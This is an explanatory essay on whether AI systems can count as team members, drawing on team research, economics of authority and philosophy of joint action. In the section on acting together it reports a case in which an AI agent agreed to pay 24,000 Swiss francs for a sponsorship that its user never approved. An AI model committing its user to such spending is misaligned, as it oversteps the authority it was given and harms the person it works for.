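# Can an AI system be a member of a team? Participation, responsibility and the final decision

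## What a team is, and what AI systems do in one

A human-AI team is a group in which at least one person and at least one AI system work towards a common goal. The phrase comes from research in psychology and computer science, and it has spread to workplaces as AI systems have begun to read records, propose actions, raise objections and send messages. Some firms now list AI systems on their organisational charts. People disagree about whether such a system is a member of the team or something the team uses. This matters in practice because membership usually brings rights and duties, including a share of the responsibility when things go wrong.

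Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, imagine a complex brain operation in 2030. Neurosurgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and surgical technicians work with a decision-support system that combines findings from brain imaging. The system suggests a course of action, and not everyone in the room agrees with it. Shaikh and Eppich, who write for people who train clinicians through simulated cases, describe AI agents as "active participants" and count them as members of healthcare teams. They leave open how responsibility should be attributed, which they see as a matter for ethical frameworks that do not yet exist.

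The word "member" covers four separate roles in this case. The system contributes work by combining the imaging findings. It also gives the team a recommendation, and the team has to respond. Someone, presumably the lead surgeon, must then decide whether to follow the recommendation. If the patient comes to harm, someone must answer for the result to the family, the hospital and perhaps a court.

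People on a team usually do some of the work, speak up, take part in decisions and answer for results, but not everyone does all four. A scrub nurse works, speaks up and answers for the instrument count, but does not choose the surgical approach. So someone can belong to a team without having decision rights. An AI system departs further from the usual pattern. It may do much of the work and a good deal of the talking, but it is doubtful whether it decides anything or could answer for anything.

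*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project in which a human operator handed the writing of code, and much of the technical review, to AI agents. The agents could propose code, findings and lessons for later work, but the operator controlled what became a lasting part of the project and what went into production. She also kept production data out of the agents' reach. She did not need to reconstruct every decision the agents had made, but she did need to know what each reviewing agent had looked at and what conclusions its output could support. Adding another AI reviewer therefore moved part of the oversight work without removing it.

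### What makes a group a team

Organisational researchers have never agreed on one definition of a team. Benishek and Lazzara (2019), in *Teams in a New Era*, compared thirty definitions against six elements: two or more members, interdependence, a shared goal, social interaction, distinct roles, and a place inside a larger organisation. Only two definitions contain all six. The most common element is interdependence, meaning that members need one another's work to finish their own.

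*Embracing Complexity* (Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019), a review of a decade of team research, adopts a standard definition from Kozlowski and Ilgen (2006). It defines a team as two or more individuals who interact socially, share at least one goal, come together to do work relevant to an organisation, depend on one another in doing it, and have different roles and responsibilities. The team also has a boundary and sits inside a larger organisation. A common questionnaire for diagnosing teams tests for the boundary with a question about whether every member can identify who is on the team and who is not. In the operating theatre, everyone could list the clinicians but would disagree about whether the AI system belongs on the list.

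In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) define a human-AI team as at least one human working towards a common goal with at least one autonomous agent that has partial or high self-governance over its decisions, adaptation or communication. Shaikh and Eppich use the same definition. It leaves out distinct roles and the team boundary, and instead sets a condition on the agent's self-governance. Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate over whether AI systems are full teammates, and note that many of the AI "team members" in experiments are better seen as tools.

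Other definitions are stricter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes O'Neill and colleagues, who hold that humans and autonomous systems form a team only if people recognise the AI system as a team member with a distinct role. By that definition, the same system could be a teammate in one theatre and equipment in the next. *Developing and testing an instrument to measure the presence of conditions*, a study of quality-improvement groups, cites Cohen and Bailey's definition of an ordinary team, which also requires members to share responsibility for outcomes.

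| Element | Kozlowski and Ilgen: work team | Cohen and Bailey: work team | Schmutz and colleagues: human-AI team | O'Neill and colleagues: human-autonomy team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Required | Not named | Required | Required |
| Interdependent tasks | Required | Required | Only "working together" | Required |
| Distinct roles | Required | Not named | Not named | Required |
| Boundary | Required | Required | Not named | Not named |
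| Autonomy of the AI system | Does not apply | Does not apply | Required, partial or high | Required |
| Recognition | Not named | Of the group as a unit | Not named | Of each member |
| Shared responsibility for outcomes | Not named | Required | Not named | Not named |

An AI system can plausibly meet a definition built from goals and interdependent tasks, but a definition that includes responsibility, as in the last row, is much harder for it to meet. Both kinds of definition can appear in a single work. Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026), in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, write that activities in a team require mutual accountability from all members. They also asked 50 researchers which properties of good human teams carry over to teams with AI, and gave them four example teams to discuss, including a shepherd with sheepdogs. The dogs and the shepherd depend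 on each other and have a clear purpose, but nobody holds the dogs accountable if a sheep is lost.

Some researchers deliberately use the vocabulary of teams loosely. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, "teaming" means the process of working together, and viewing an AI system as a prospective teammate does not imply that it has human-like agency. The paper adds that people then need to clarify the lines of authority and responsibility.

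### Tools, AI agents and role-holders

A tool performs a step when somebody uses it, and the user chooses when and for what purpose. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. A role-holder is someone who occupies a position in a group, as a company director does even after saying nothing all year. "Tool" and "AI agent" describe how something operates, while "role-holder" describes how a group is organized, so a system does not become a role-holder simply by becoming more capable.

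A role-holder has a *social status*, meaning a recognised position in a group that carries rights, duties and claims on others. The term does not refer here to prestige. An anaesthetist, for example, has a right to see the patient's record, a duty to monitor the patient, and a claim on the surgeon to be told before anything changes.

Developers often give AI agents the names of human jobs, which can obscure what the agents are allowed to decide. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that labels such as planner, critic or analyst describe what an agent is expected to do and may leave its decision rights unspecified. An agent labelled "critic" may find a fault but have no power to stop the work. In the Virtual Lab, a research system made up of several AI agents, one agent is called the principal investigator, a title that in a university belongs to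 the scientist in charge. This agent directs the other agents' discussions, but a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat authority as specific to each action, so permission to propose, recommend, carry out, approve or stop something has to be settled separately.

### Speaking, deciding and answering

*Communicative participation* means contributing to a team's exchanges by reporting, warning, recommending, objecting or asking. The system in the operating theatre does this when it suggests a course of action, and would do so again if it objected to the surgeon's alternative. A *final decision* is the choice that commits the team to act, made and stated by someone entitled to make it. This entitlement distinguishes it from a recommendation, which does not commit the team even if it is better reasoned than the decision that follows.

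*Answerability* means being someone who can be asked for reasons, held to them, and required to make amends or bear a sanction. Philosophers sometimes use the word for the demand for reasons alone. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a person answerable for a harmful course of events owes an explanation, and blame becomes an issue only if the explanation fails. Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses a wider notion, close to the full definition: an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a group of customers, if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun finds that in too many cases today's AI meets none of these conditions. Researchers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where harm occurs and no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it.

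In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In an approval process, formal authority is the right to approve, and real authority is control over what ends up being chosen. Different people hold the two when the person with the right to decide knows less than the person who makes the proposals.

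Their model has a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, which would earn her a profit of B. If she is not, and the subordinate is, she accepts the subordinate's favourite, which earns her on average a fraction α of B. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

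EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a surgeon can work out the best course herself in one case out of five (E = 0.2), a system can find it in nine out of ten (e = 0.9), and the system's proposals match her preferred outcomes closely enough that α is also 0.9. She then accepts the system's proposal unexamined in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although she has the right to overrule it every time. Her expected result is about 0.85B, but it would fall to 0.2B if she refused every proposal she could not check. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for a poorly informed superior and no sign of laziness. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both may well be present during an operation.

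The subordinate in this model has his own interests, but an AI system may not. Park (2026) still applies the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park attributes the possible conflict of objectives to the vendor, whose training of the model limits what it will recommend. The organisation using the model cannot undo the vendor's choices.

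### Kinds of human-AI team

Human-AI teams divide speaking and deciding in very different ways. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 studies from 53 experimental papers, all from before April 2025. They looked at how tasks depended on each other, whether members could swap roles, who led and how they passed messages. Five types cover about three-quarters of the papers.

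- AI assistant (18 studies). One person and one AI system act in turn, and the person stays in charge. At the entrance to a restricted building, for example, a system compares a face with a record and recommends letting the visitor in or not, and a human accepts or rejects the recommendation.
- Ad hoc dependency team (11 studies). Three or more participants with different roles work as a unit and share the lead, usually for a single task. In one simulation four clinicians diagnosed and treated a patient with an AI system that suggested diagnoses and also ran the ventilation automatically. This type is the nearest to the brain operation.
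- Ad hoc forced dependency team (6 studies). One person and one AI system go back and forth, typically because each has information or abilities that the other lacks, and one of them leads throughout. A security analyst, for instance, discusses evidence of an intrusion with a system that has logged the suspicious activity, and then makes the decision.
- Paired equanimity (4 studies). One person and one AI system do the same job and share the lead. All four studies used games, among them a moon landing. A workplace equivalent would be a report that an employee and an AI system draft together, with each revising the other's sections.
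- Group equanimity (3 studies). Three or more participants have interchangeable roles. One study placed an AI system in a group of six to eight students doing management coursework, and a brainstorming meeting in which an AI system adds ideas alongside the staff has the same shape.

Across the whole set of studies, Hughes and Habli found that AI systems mostly advised others (32 studies) and rarely managed them (two), while people mostly managed (20) and rarely advised (four). Humans and AI systems did not negotiate from opposing positions in any of the studies, so these experiments offer little guidance on a theatre team that disagrees with its AI system.

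Hughes and Habli also doubt that all of these groups are teams. In the AI assistant type, the person could do the entire task alone, and only the person may make the final decision. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes such a system more than a tool. If a human-AI team must include an AI system that has unique capabilities and that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies do not qualify.

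### Three views of membership

Richter and Schwabe (2025) argue in *There is No ‘AI’ in ‘TEAM’! Or is there?* that an AI system can be a member of a team. They accept that available AI lacks consciousness and intentions, but base membership on contributions that complement those of the humans.

On the opposing view, an AI system cannot be a team member, however useful it becomes. *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who calls the word "partner" a mistake and recommends treating AI as a powerful tool whose input people consider carefully.

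A view between these two is that an AI system can take part in the team's discussions without holding a position in the team. It reports, warns, recommends and objects, while social status, the final decision and answerability stay with people.

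## The case for counting an AI system as a team member

Some people count an AI system as a team member because of what it contributes to the work, others because of how it behaves towards the people around it, and others because those people see a mind in it. A more practical argument is that teams listen more to a teammate than to an assistant. An organisation that accepted any of these arguments would still have to settle who decides and who answers for mistakes.

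### Contribution to a shared goal

Richter and Schwabe accept that AI fails the traditional tests of membership, which require shared understanding and common goals, but conclude that the tests need revising. They argue that collaboration works because each side supplies what the other lacks. People provide background information, clear objectives and knowledge of the context. The system processes this material, finds patterns and makes predictions. People then refine the results and fit them into larger decisions.

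A contributor also has to act in some sense, or every useful object would be a team member. Here Richter and Schwabe draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Engineers have written software on this pattern, with a representation of its surroundings ("beliefs"), goals ("desires") and plans for reaching them ("intentions"). In one example, an elderly-care system chooses between serving a resident pizza, which would please them now, and a healthier meal. Richter and Schwabe grant that such software has no true desires, but they think the approximation is close enough for it to play a more autonomous part in a team. They also think people often do well to follow their natural tendency to treat it as an agent.

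Richter and Schwabe's main example is brainstorming, which suits AI because the contributions are anonymous and odd ideas are welcome. When Schwabe and others built a digital participant, they had to match the tone and length of a typical human contribution, and they knew of no earlier research on either. Richter and Schwabe also cite a study in which people who brainstormed with such an agent became free riders, contributing less themselves. They take this to show that the system and the people each had a role that affected the outcome. The finding is weak evidence of membership, though, because people also do less of the work themselves when they use a tool such as a calculator.

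Isabella Seeber and eleven colleagues, including Schwabe, gave an early statement of this view in 2020. Wright (2021), in *Machines as teammates*, summarises their paper, a research agenda with more questions than answers. Seeber and colleagues distinguish an AI teammate from an AI assistant. They imagine a teammate that can assess millions of alternatives and could lead the group on the issues it handles best, and they ask whether it should receive credit for its work. They also warn that people who depend too much on the system could lose skills of their own, and that its analysis could reinforce opinions the team already holds.

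The strongest support for the argument is that people already apply a similar standard to each other. A statistician who joins a drug trial for its last month may know little about the disease and have little interest in it. The others still count her as part of the team because they cannot finish without her analysis. If limited understanding and a goal adopted from others do not exclude her, it seems arbitrary to exclude an AI system for the same shortcomings.

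If the argument is sound, a manager who plans a project around its human members alone has left out something the result depends on. Richter and Schwabe's first proposition is cautious. They write that AI may not meet the traditional criteria but contributes meaningfully to collective outcomes, so the term "team" remains relevant to groups of people and AI systems. This is a claim about the group, and a group can be a team while relying on something that is not a member of it. Surgeons, for example, cannot operate without an anaesthetic machine, which contributes to the shared goal throughout the operation. Richter and Schwabe need the point about agency to count the AI system as a member but not the machine, and that point rests partly on how people are inclined to see the system.

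Contributing to the work also does not give someone the right to make the final decision. The statistician's analysis may determine whether the drug reaches patients, but a regulator approves it. She can be called on to defend her figures, whatever they turned out to be worth, because she is a professional who agreed to do the work. Richter and Schwabe do not claim otherwise for AI. Their questions for future research include how decision-making authority should be distributed and whether AI teammates have rights. They also observe that when a system makes suggestions throughout the work, it becomes hard to tell whether a decision was the person's or the system's. So the more closely the two depend on each other, the harder it may be to find out who should answer for an error.

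### Behaving like a good colleague

Some soldiers have held military funerals for "fallen" robots and awarded them medals of honour. In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) ask whether people who treat robots as valued colleagues are making a mistake. They answer that being a good colleague involves many things, and that robots can behave in ways that meet many of these criteria. Most of their argument applies equally to software.

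Much of Nyholm and Smids's argument depends on their claim that the inner lives of friends and romantic partners matter more to us than those of colleagues. Someone who learned that an old friend had never felt anything for him would think the friendship had been a sham. If he learned that the payroll manager found everyone at work boring, he might be a little hurt, but the payroll would be as accurate as before.

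In The Ethics Blog (2020), the ethicist Pär Segerdahl describes a grocery store manager who advertised for staff who "like people", with the phrase in quotation marks. The manager wanted a greeting, a nod and a smile, and was not asking what applicants felt. Segerdahl asks why employers who can recruit people this way should not want "pleasant" and "reliable" robots in the same spirit. He worries that people will in time forget the quotation marks.

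Segerdahl also restates Nyholm and Smids's criteria. Nyholm and Smids do not intend the list to be exhaustive, and current AI systems meet some criteria much better than others.

- A good colleague works well with others to achieve goals. This is the easiest criterion for a machine. Nyholm and Smids stress that working with robots can make people more effective, and a warehouse robot that brings the right goods at the right time already does so.
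- A good colleague can chat and helps to keep work pleasant. Nyholm and Smids thought that robots could hold enjoyable conversations, and language models have since made this far easier.
- A good colleague does not bully, and treats others respectfully. A system can be courteous without fail. Whether that amounts to respect depends on whether respect is a way of acting or an attitude, and the argument needs it to be a way of acting.
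- A good colleague provides support as needed. A system can find a document or explain a procedure at two in the morning. Nyholm himself later argued that robots cannot show solidarity, because this takes an understanding of another person's situation and certain emotional capacities.
- A good colleague learns and develops with others. Nyholm and Smids suggest that self-learning robots could build long-term relationships with people. A system that keeps notes on a team's past cases can do something like this, at least until the supplier replaces it with a new version.
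- A good colleague is consistently at work and reliable. A system takes no holidays, but it can also make mistakes that no experienced person would make, and people then have trouble knowing when to rely on it.
- A good colleague takes account of the state other people are in and has similar values about work. A system could hold back routine messages when a nurse is overloaded. Sharing a value is harder, because it normally means caring about something, and a system that follows the hospital's priorities may not care about them.
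- A good colleague may also do some socialising. Nyholm and Smids call this "trickier" for robots. It is also the item that matters least, as plenty of good colleagues go straight home after work.

On this reading, an AI system does well on goals, conversation and courtesy, and fairly well on practical support. The other items are more doubtful, some because of how the systems work today and others because they seem to involve an inner life after all. Nyholm has since become more cautious, writing in 2024 that robots could be good colleagues to a degree, "perhaps only a very limited degree". *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues* (Bieber and Unruh, 2025) reports this change of emphasis and goes further, arguing that AI systems can provide only some of what makes relationships with colleagues valuable.

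If Nyholm and Smids are right, the soldiers who value a robot for how it did its job are not necessarily confused, and firms could reasonably judge an AI system by many of the standards they use for staff. But someone can behave like a good colleague without being one. A courteous and reliable courier who comes every day may do better on the list than many people in the office. Bieber and Unruh quote a definition under which two people are colleagues if they share the same work, the same institution or purpose, or the same status or level of responsibility. An AI system that checks contracts alongside a lawyer shares her work, but it does not share her level of responsibility, and the definition refers to "two people".

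No criterion on Nyholm and Smids's list gives a colleague the right to approve or refuse anything. Reliability comes closest to answerability, but a reliable colleague is one who seldom makes mistakes, and answerability concerns what happens after a mistake. If the grocery store hires a man for his smile and he short-changes a customer, the manager can ask him to explain, and can discipline or dismiss him if the explanation is poor. The advertisement didn't need to mention this because it would be true of any applicant. Lists of what makes a good colleague probably leave answerability out for the same reason. So a robot could meet every criterion on the list and still lack the answerability that all the human candidates had.

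### Being seen to have a mind

A third argument is that an AI system's membership depends on how the people on the team perceive it. *A colleague who doesn't exist*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises research published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to this research, an AI system becomes a member when people begin to attribute a mind to it, not when it reaches some level of competence. Psychologists call this mind perception and divide it into agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel and have inner states). People have to see enough of both before the system can count as a member, so the same system may be a colleague to one person and a tool to another.

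In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) surveyed 751 employees in the United States who used AI at work at least once a week. The more these employees regarded their system as a teammate, the more agency and experience they attributed to it. The survey cannot show which came first. People may accept a system as a teammate because they see a mind in it, or they may start to see a mind in it after accepting it as a teammate.

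Most AI systems fall short on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people attributed moderate agency but little experience to AI systems. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people to rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT. They rated it below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and above only robots for experience. Harris-Watson and her co-authors found a similar gap when they asked 485 students to imagine a newcomer joining their team. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students gave a human newcomer about 5.9 for both agency and experience, and an AI newcomer 4.5 for agency and less than 2.7 for experience. If membership requires people to see plenty of both, few AI systems are members yet.

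The best case for the social argument is that many positions exist only because people recognise them. A group of friends playing football in a park has a captain if the players treat somebody as captain. Membership of an informal team may well work the same way. But recognising someone as a member takes more than seeing a mind in them. A surgeon sees a mind in the patient, and footballers see minds in their opponents, but patients and opponents are not teammates. So seeing a mind in an AI system could at most be one condition for its membership, and people would still have to admit it to the group.

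If the argument is sound as psychology, it predicts when people will treat an AI system as one of them. According to the Poznań account, the perception depends partly on the system's name and voice, whether it refers to its "thoughts", and whether it apologises for mistakes. Many of these are design choices. If membership were nothing more than this perception, a supplier could add a member to a hospital team, or remove one, by changing how its product talks. And if three people on a team of five saw a mind in the system and two did not, there would be no single answer to whether it belonged.

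Alexandra Harris-Watson, who works in organisational psychology at Purdue University, makes a more modest claim in an interview with Hoffa (2026), in *Teammate or tool?*. She says that, to some extent, what matters is what people think of AI and not what it can do. That is plausible for trust and cooperation, but much less so for authority and answerability, which even outside AI do not depend on whether people think something has a mind. Most people think that babies have feelings, but nobody gives them authority or holds them to account. Limited companies sign contracts and pay damages, although hardly anyone thinks that they have feelings.

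*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reviews studies which found that people attribute to AI systems some capacity to do right or wrong. People may therefore blame a system after an accident. But blaming the system does not compensate the injured person or make the system able to do so.

### A wider hearing for teammates

The team researcher Leslie DeChurch argues that people will have to see AI as a "full blown member of the team" to get its full benefit. In an interview with PERSONALquarterly (2023), she says that people give a teammate far more latitude to contribute, both to the task and to the way the team works, while an assistant can make only limited contributions.

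If an AI system detects a drug interaction during an operation, staff who think of it as an assistant for reading brain scans may ignore its warning as outside its job. They might listen to the same warning from a teammate. A team that treats a capable system as a narrow tool, and listens only to what it asked for, will miss some things it needed to know.

DeChurch adds that people value an AI teammate only to the degree that it makes foundational contributions to the work. Without them, any attempt it makes to lead the team or improve the team's social climate fails. Harris-Watson reached a compatible result in a 2023 experiment that Hoffa describes, in which participants believed their partner was an AI system, although it was a person. The partner's competence and likeability both affected how participants responded, but competence mattered more, whereas people usually put likeability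 first when they choose human partners. The social and practical arguments therefore depend a good deal on the functional one.

People limit what they let even a useful AI system do. DeChurch describes experiments in which an AI system tried to improve a team's discussion, for example by steering people away from criticism while they were still producing ideas. This advice addresses a known weakness of human teams, but people did not like it. They appreciated help with the task but were unwilling to let AI tell them how to deal with one another.

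DeChurch gives a reason to treat an AI system as a member, but not evidence that it is one. A parent may have good reason to treat a nervous teenager as an experienced driver, but this does not make the teenager experienced. DeChurch's reason also holds only if treating the system as a member has the promised effect. Harris-Watson told Hoffa that research had not yet shown any benefit from calling AI systems teammates, and her recent work suggests that the label may make people less willing to work with them. DeChurch could reply that the label is only a means of getting people to see the system as a teammate, and that what matters is whether they do.

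More room for input also gives the system no right to decide, although it can shift control over what the team does. The surgeon in the earlier example accepted the system's proposal unexamined in 72% of cases. Suppose her team makes 100 decisions a month and the same rate applies. If the team consults the system as an assistant on 20 of them, it accepts about 14 proposals unexamined. If the team comes to see the system as a teammate and consults it on 80, that number rises to about 58. The surgeon still has the same right to overrule the system, and she must still explain a bad result to the patient's family.

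## The case against counting an AI system as a team member

People who don't count an AI system as a team member can still accept that it is useful, courteous and worth listening to. Some of them think a teammate must be conscious. Others think that people who act together owe each other something, and that an AI system can neither owe anything nor claim it. Another concern is what workers would lose if AI systems replaced their colleagues. A practical objection from engineering is that designers who picture a machine as a teammate tend to build a worse machine.

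### Partners in a weak sense

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, accept that a machine can be a partner of sorts but think it cannot be a teammate. They classify interactions between people and machines by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks. These two criteria separate coordination, collaboration and cooperation. A fourth kind, social partnership, depends on what sort of beings the partners are.

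| Kind of interaction | Shared goal | Do humans anticipate everything the machine may do? | Example | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | A virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's memory | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by humans | Yes | A robot arm passes parts to a worker in a programmed order | Weak |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by humans | No | A rover finds its own routes on an unexplored planet | Weak |
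| Social partnership | Does not define it | Does not define it | Two surgeons operate together | Strong |

In Schmidt and Loidolt's example, a solar-powered rover keeps driving through the shade and warns the scientists on Earth when they try to steer it into the sun. Months later, the scientists discover previously unknown energy fields that make the sunlit route the worse one. The rover contributed to a discovery that nobody had planned, although only the scientists understood what the discovery meant. Working with an AI agent built on a language model also counts as cooperation, because nobody has worked out in advance everything the agent might write or do.

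Schmidt and Loidolt can accept weak partnership because they define agency broadly. They count a machine as an agent if it controls some part of the situation. An electric toy car that steers by programmed rules is an agent in a limited sense, while a wind-up toy is not. If they had required consciousness for agency, every machine would have been a mere tool by definition, and that would have settled the question of partnership.

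Schmidt and Loidolt require much more for the strong kind. A social partner must be someone whom others can treat as an end in itself, which is Kant's phrase for not treating a person merely as a means. Partners do use each other, but a partnership cannot survive if one of them only ever sees the other as useful. Schmidt and Loidolt know of no convincing account of how an AI system could be an end in itself, and doubt there could be one without consciousness. They reserve the words "team" and "teammate" for conscious agents, partly to discourage people from imagining human qualities in machines.

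They also deny that the user's attitude can settle the matter, contrary to the argument from mind perception. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) supports their caution. In this experiment with 56 people, those who were told they depended on a computer came to feel part of a team with it. If a computer of the mid-1990s could produce this feeling, the feeling is weak evidence of what the machine is.

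They also argue that trusting someone means believing in that person's good will, whereas a machine can only be reliable or unreliable. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses a broader notion of trust, which covers whether something is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. People mostly ask about the first two when they deal with machines, but Wood thinks they sometimes have good reason to ask about the others. For example, a weapons system that holds back when civilians are near may strike less reliably than a rival system but still be more ethical. This is a fair point about the system's behaviour, but the sincerity seems to belong to the people who built in the restraint.

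Schmidt and Loidolt's position is not entirely consistent. They start from the premise that a tool cannot be a partner, but later say that machines remain tools even in cooperation. They also say that human-machine collaboration lacks joint commitments, and then that collaboration makes such commitments necessary. If a machine can be both a tool and a partner, a supporter of AI membership may ask why it can't be both a tool and a teammate.

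The supporter can add that work teams are often not very social. An agency nurse who covers a single night shift is on the team, even though she may have no relationship with the other staff beyond the work and they may value her only for getting them through the night. But if they refuse her a break, they wrong her, and she can complain. Nobody wrongs today's AI systems in this way if Schmidt and Loidolt are right that these systems have no experiences or desires. The objection is therefore more convincing if it is about the claims team members have on one another than if it is about warm relations between them.

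### What acting together requires

Two strangers on a crowded pavement can adjust their steps to each other without walking together. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, they lack the interlocking intentions of people who act together. Each person in a joint action intends that they do the thing together, and that they do it because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on legal liability, draws five conditions from Bratman's work and considers whether AI agents meet them.

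- **Shared intention.** Each party intends that they do the task together, which is more than intending to do a part of it. An AI agent can represent the joint task as its goal, but Yao denies that current systems form intentions of this kind.
- **Interlocking plans.** Each party's plan relies on what the other will do. An agent can divide a job into steps and leave some of them to the user, so it can come close to meeting this condition.
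- **Mutual responsiveness.** Each party adjusts to the other as the work goes on. Agents do well here, since they revise their work when a user objects.
- **Persistence.** Each party stays committed for as long as the other does. An agent can work at a task for hours, although this may not amount to commitment. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, also lists a commitment to mutual support. Agents often help when a user asks, but again it is unclear that they are committed to helping.
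- **Common knowledge.** Each party knows that the other intends the joint task, and knows that the other knows this. Schmidt and Loidolt describe robots that maintain a model of their human partner's intentions and knowledge. Yao holds that current AI systems cannot take part in genuine common knowledge.

Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and cites a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay that amount, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

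The agent pursued Heyneman's goal and responded to the people it dealt with, but its plan contained a step he had never accepted. An overeager human assistant could have made the same mistake. The case therefore shows that an agent's plans can fail to fit with its user's, but not that they must.

Bratman's conditions concern what the parties intend and know, while Margaret Gilbert is more interested in what they owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) holds that people who act together are jointly committed. They have obligations to one another, and none of them may leave early without the others' agreement. In one of her examples, José is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops. Marta is entitled to demand an explanation, tell him to start walking again, and rebuke him. As Bratman (2008) describes Gilbert's view, these entitlements are not essentially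 moral, so José can owe it to Marta to keep walking even if very little depends on their reaching the bank.

Suppose an employee is preparing a bid with an AI agent, and the agent stops halfway. If she sends it an angry message, it may well apologise and start again, but it is hard to believe that it owed her the work. For anything beyond a restart, she would complain to the supplier or her own IT department.

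The case is clearer still when she is the one who stops working. She can close the program and go home without the agent's agreement, and if it sent her a rebuke, she would probably turn that feature off. Her manager could properly rebuke her, because she owed the work to the firm. So the agent fits poorly as a party that owes something, and even less well as a party that is owed something, even before anyone settles whether an AI system can make a promise.

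How much this matters depends on whether Gilbert is right about joint action in general. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether acting together requires joint commitment, and about whether it requires common knowledge, so those who want to exclude AI systems cannot simply choose the most demanding theory.

Human teams also include people who barely share the team's intentions, as may be true of the statistician in the drug trial. A conscript may not care who wins the war and may hope to avoid fighting in it. He would fail some of Bratman's conditions, yet the army counts him as a member. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems lack the right intentions, but it is less effective against the point about obligations. Although the conscript never agreed to join, the army holds him to his duties whatever he intends, and owes him food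 and medical care in return.

Another objection is that collaborators have to be peers. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration implies parties who are, or behave as if they are, of similar status. They want to distinguish sharply between real peers and "faux" ones. If similar status meant equal rights, hardly any hospital team would count as collaborating, since a trainee surgeon can't overrule the consultant and a student nurse can't prescribe.

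However, Evans and her co-authors mean comparable capacities, not equal rank. The trainee has fewer rights than the consultant, but she can appeal if the hospital unfairly denies her promotion. A hospital can also give an AI system more permissions over time, but the system has no grounds for complaint if the hospital then withdraws them for no good reason, although the staff may.

### What colleagues give each other

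Bieber and Unruh focus more on what people get from having colleagues than on who belongs to a team. Colleagues who keep a professional distance can still offer each other solidarity and recognition. Those who become friends also get emotional support and appreciation for who they are. People who work closely together share the experience of doing the job and the achievement at the end.

Society benefits as well. At work, people learn to communicate, compromise and pursue goals with others, and Bieber and Unruh argue that this empowers them as citizens. Work also brings together people from different backgrounds, which supports social cohesion.

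According to Bieber and Unruh, an artificial colleague lacks three features that bear on these goods. It has no robust autonomy, so it cannot decide to quit its job or change career. It also has no inner life and lacks equal moral and political standing. These gaps matter only if the goods require more than useful help and pleasant words, so Bieber and Unruh examine each good in turn.

Solidarity often involves giving something up, as when a nurse stays late to help a colleague. An AI system gives up nothing when it helps. Recognition means more from someone who knows from experience how hard the work is. Bieber and Unruh think even sniffer dogs are better than AI systems at emotional support, because a dog's experience of life is closer to ours.

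AI systems do best on shared achievement, since they can make larger projects possible. But part of the achievement in teamwork is coping with moody or mismatched colleagues, so an AI system could reduce the achievement by removing this difficulty or increase it by bringing new ones.

The social goods depend on dealing with other citizens. An AI system might teach people to negotiate or to control their tempers, but this is at best training for relationships between equals. Bieber and Unruh add that managers will probably control the systems, which could leave workers with less power than before.

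One reply is that AI systems may improve. Bieber and Unruh concede that a far more advanced system, with robust autonomy and an inner life, could feel empathy, make real sacrifices and care about a project. They still doubt that it could provide all the goods in full. It might sense radiation, have several bodies at once or never run short of attention, and its needs might be so unlike ours that we would truly share few experiences with it. This part of their argument is more speculative. Human colleagues can share experiences despite some large differences in their senses, bodies and needs.

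One could also reply that many human colleagues provide none of these goods. Bieber and Unruh answer that people vary, whereas the missing features strictly limit what any current AI system can offer. That is a reasonable answer about the value of colleagues, but it does not settle who counts as a team member, since an accountant who never thanks anyone is still on the team. Bieber and Unruh themselves allow that AI systems could be "great team members" without providing what colleagues provide.

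Their practical proposal is the Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships. Under this principle, when governments and industry leaders who set common rules consider how a policy affects relationships at work, they should give strict priority to people's opportunities to form good relationships with other people.

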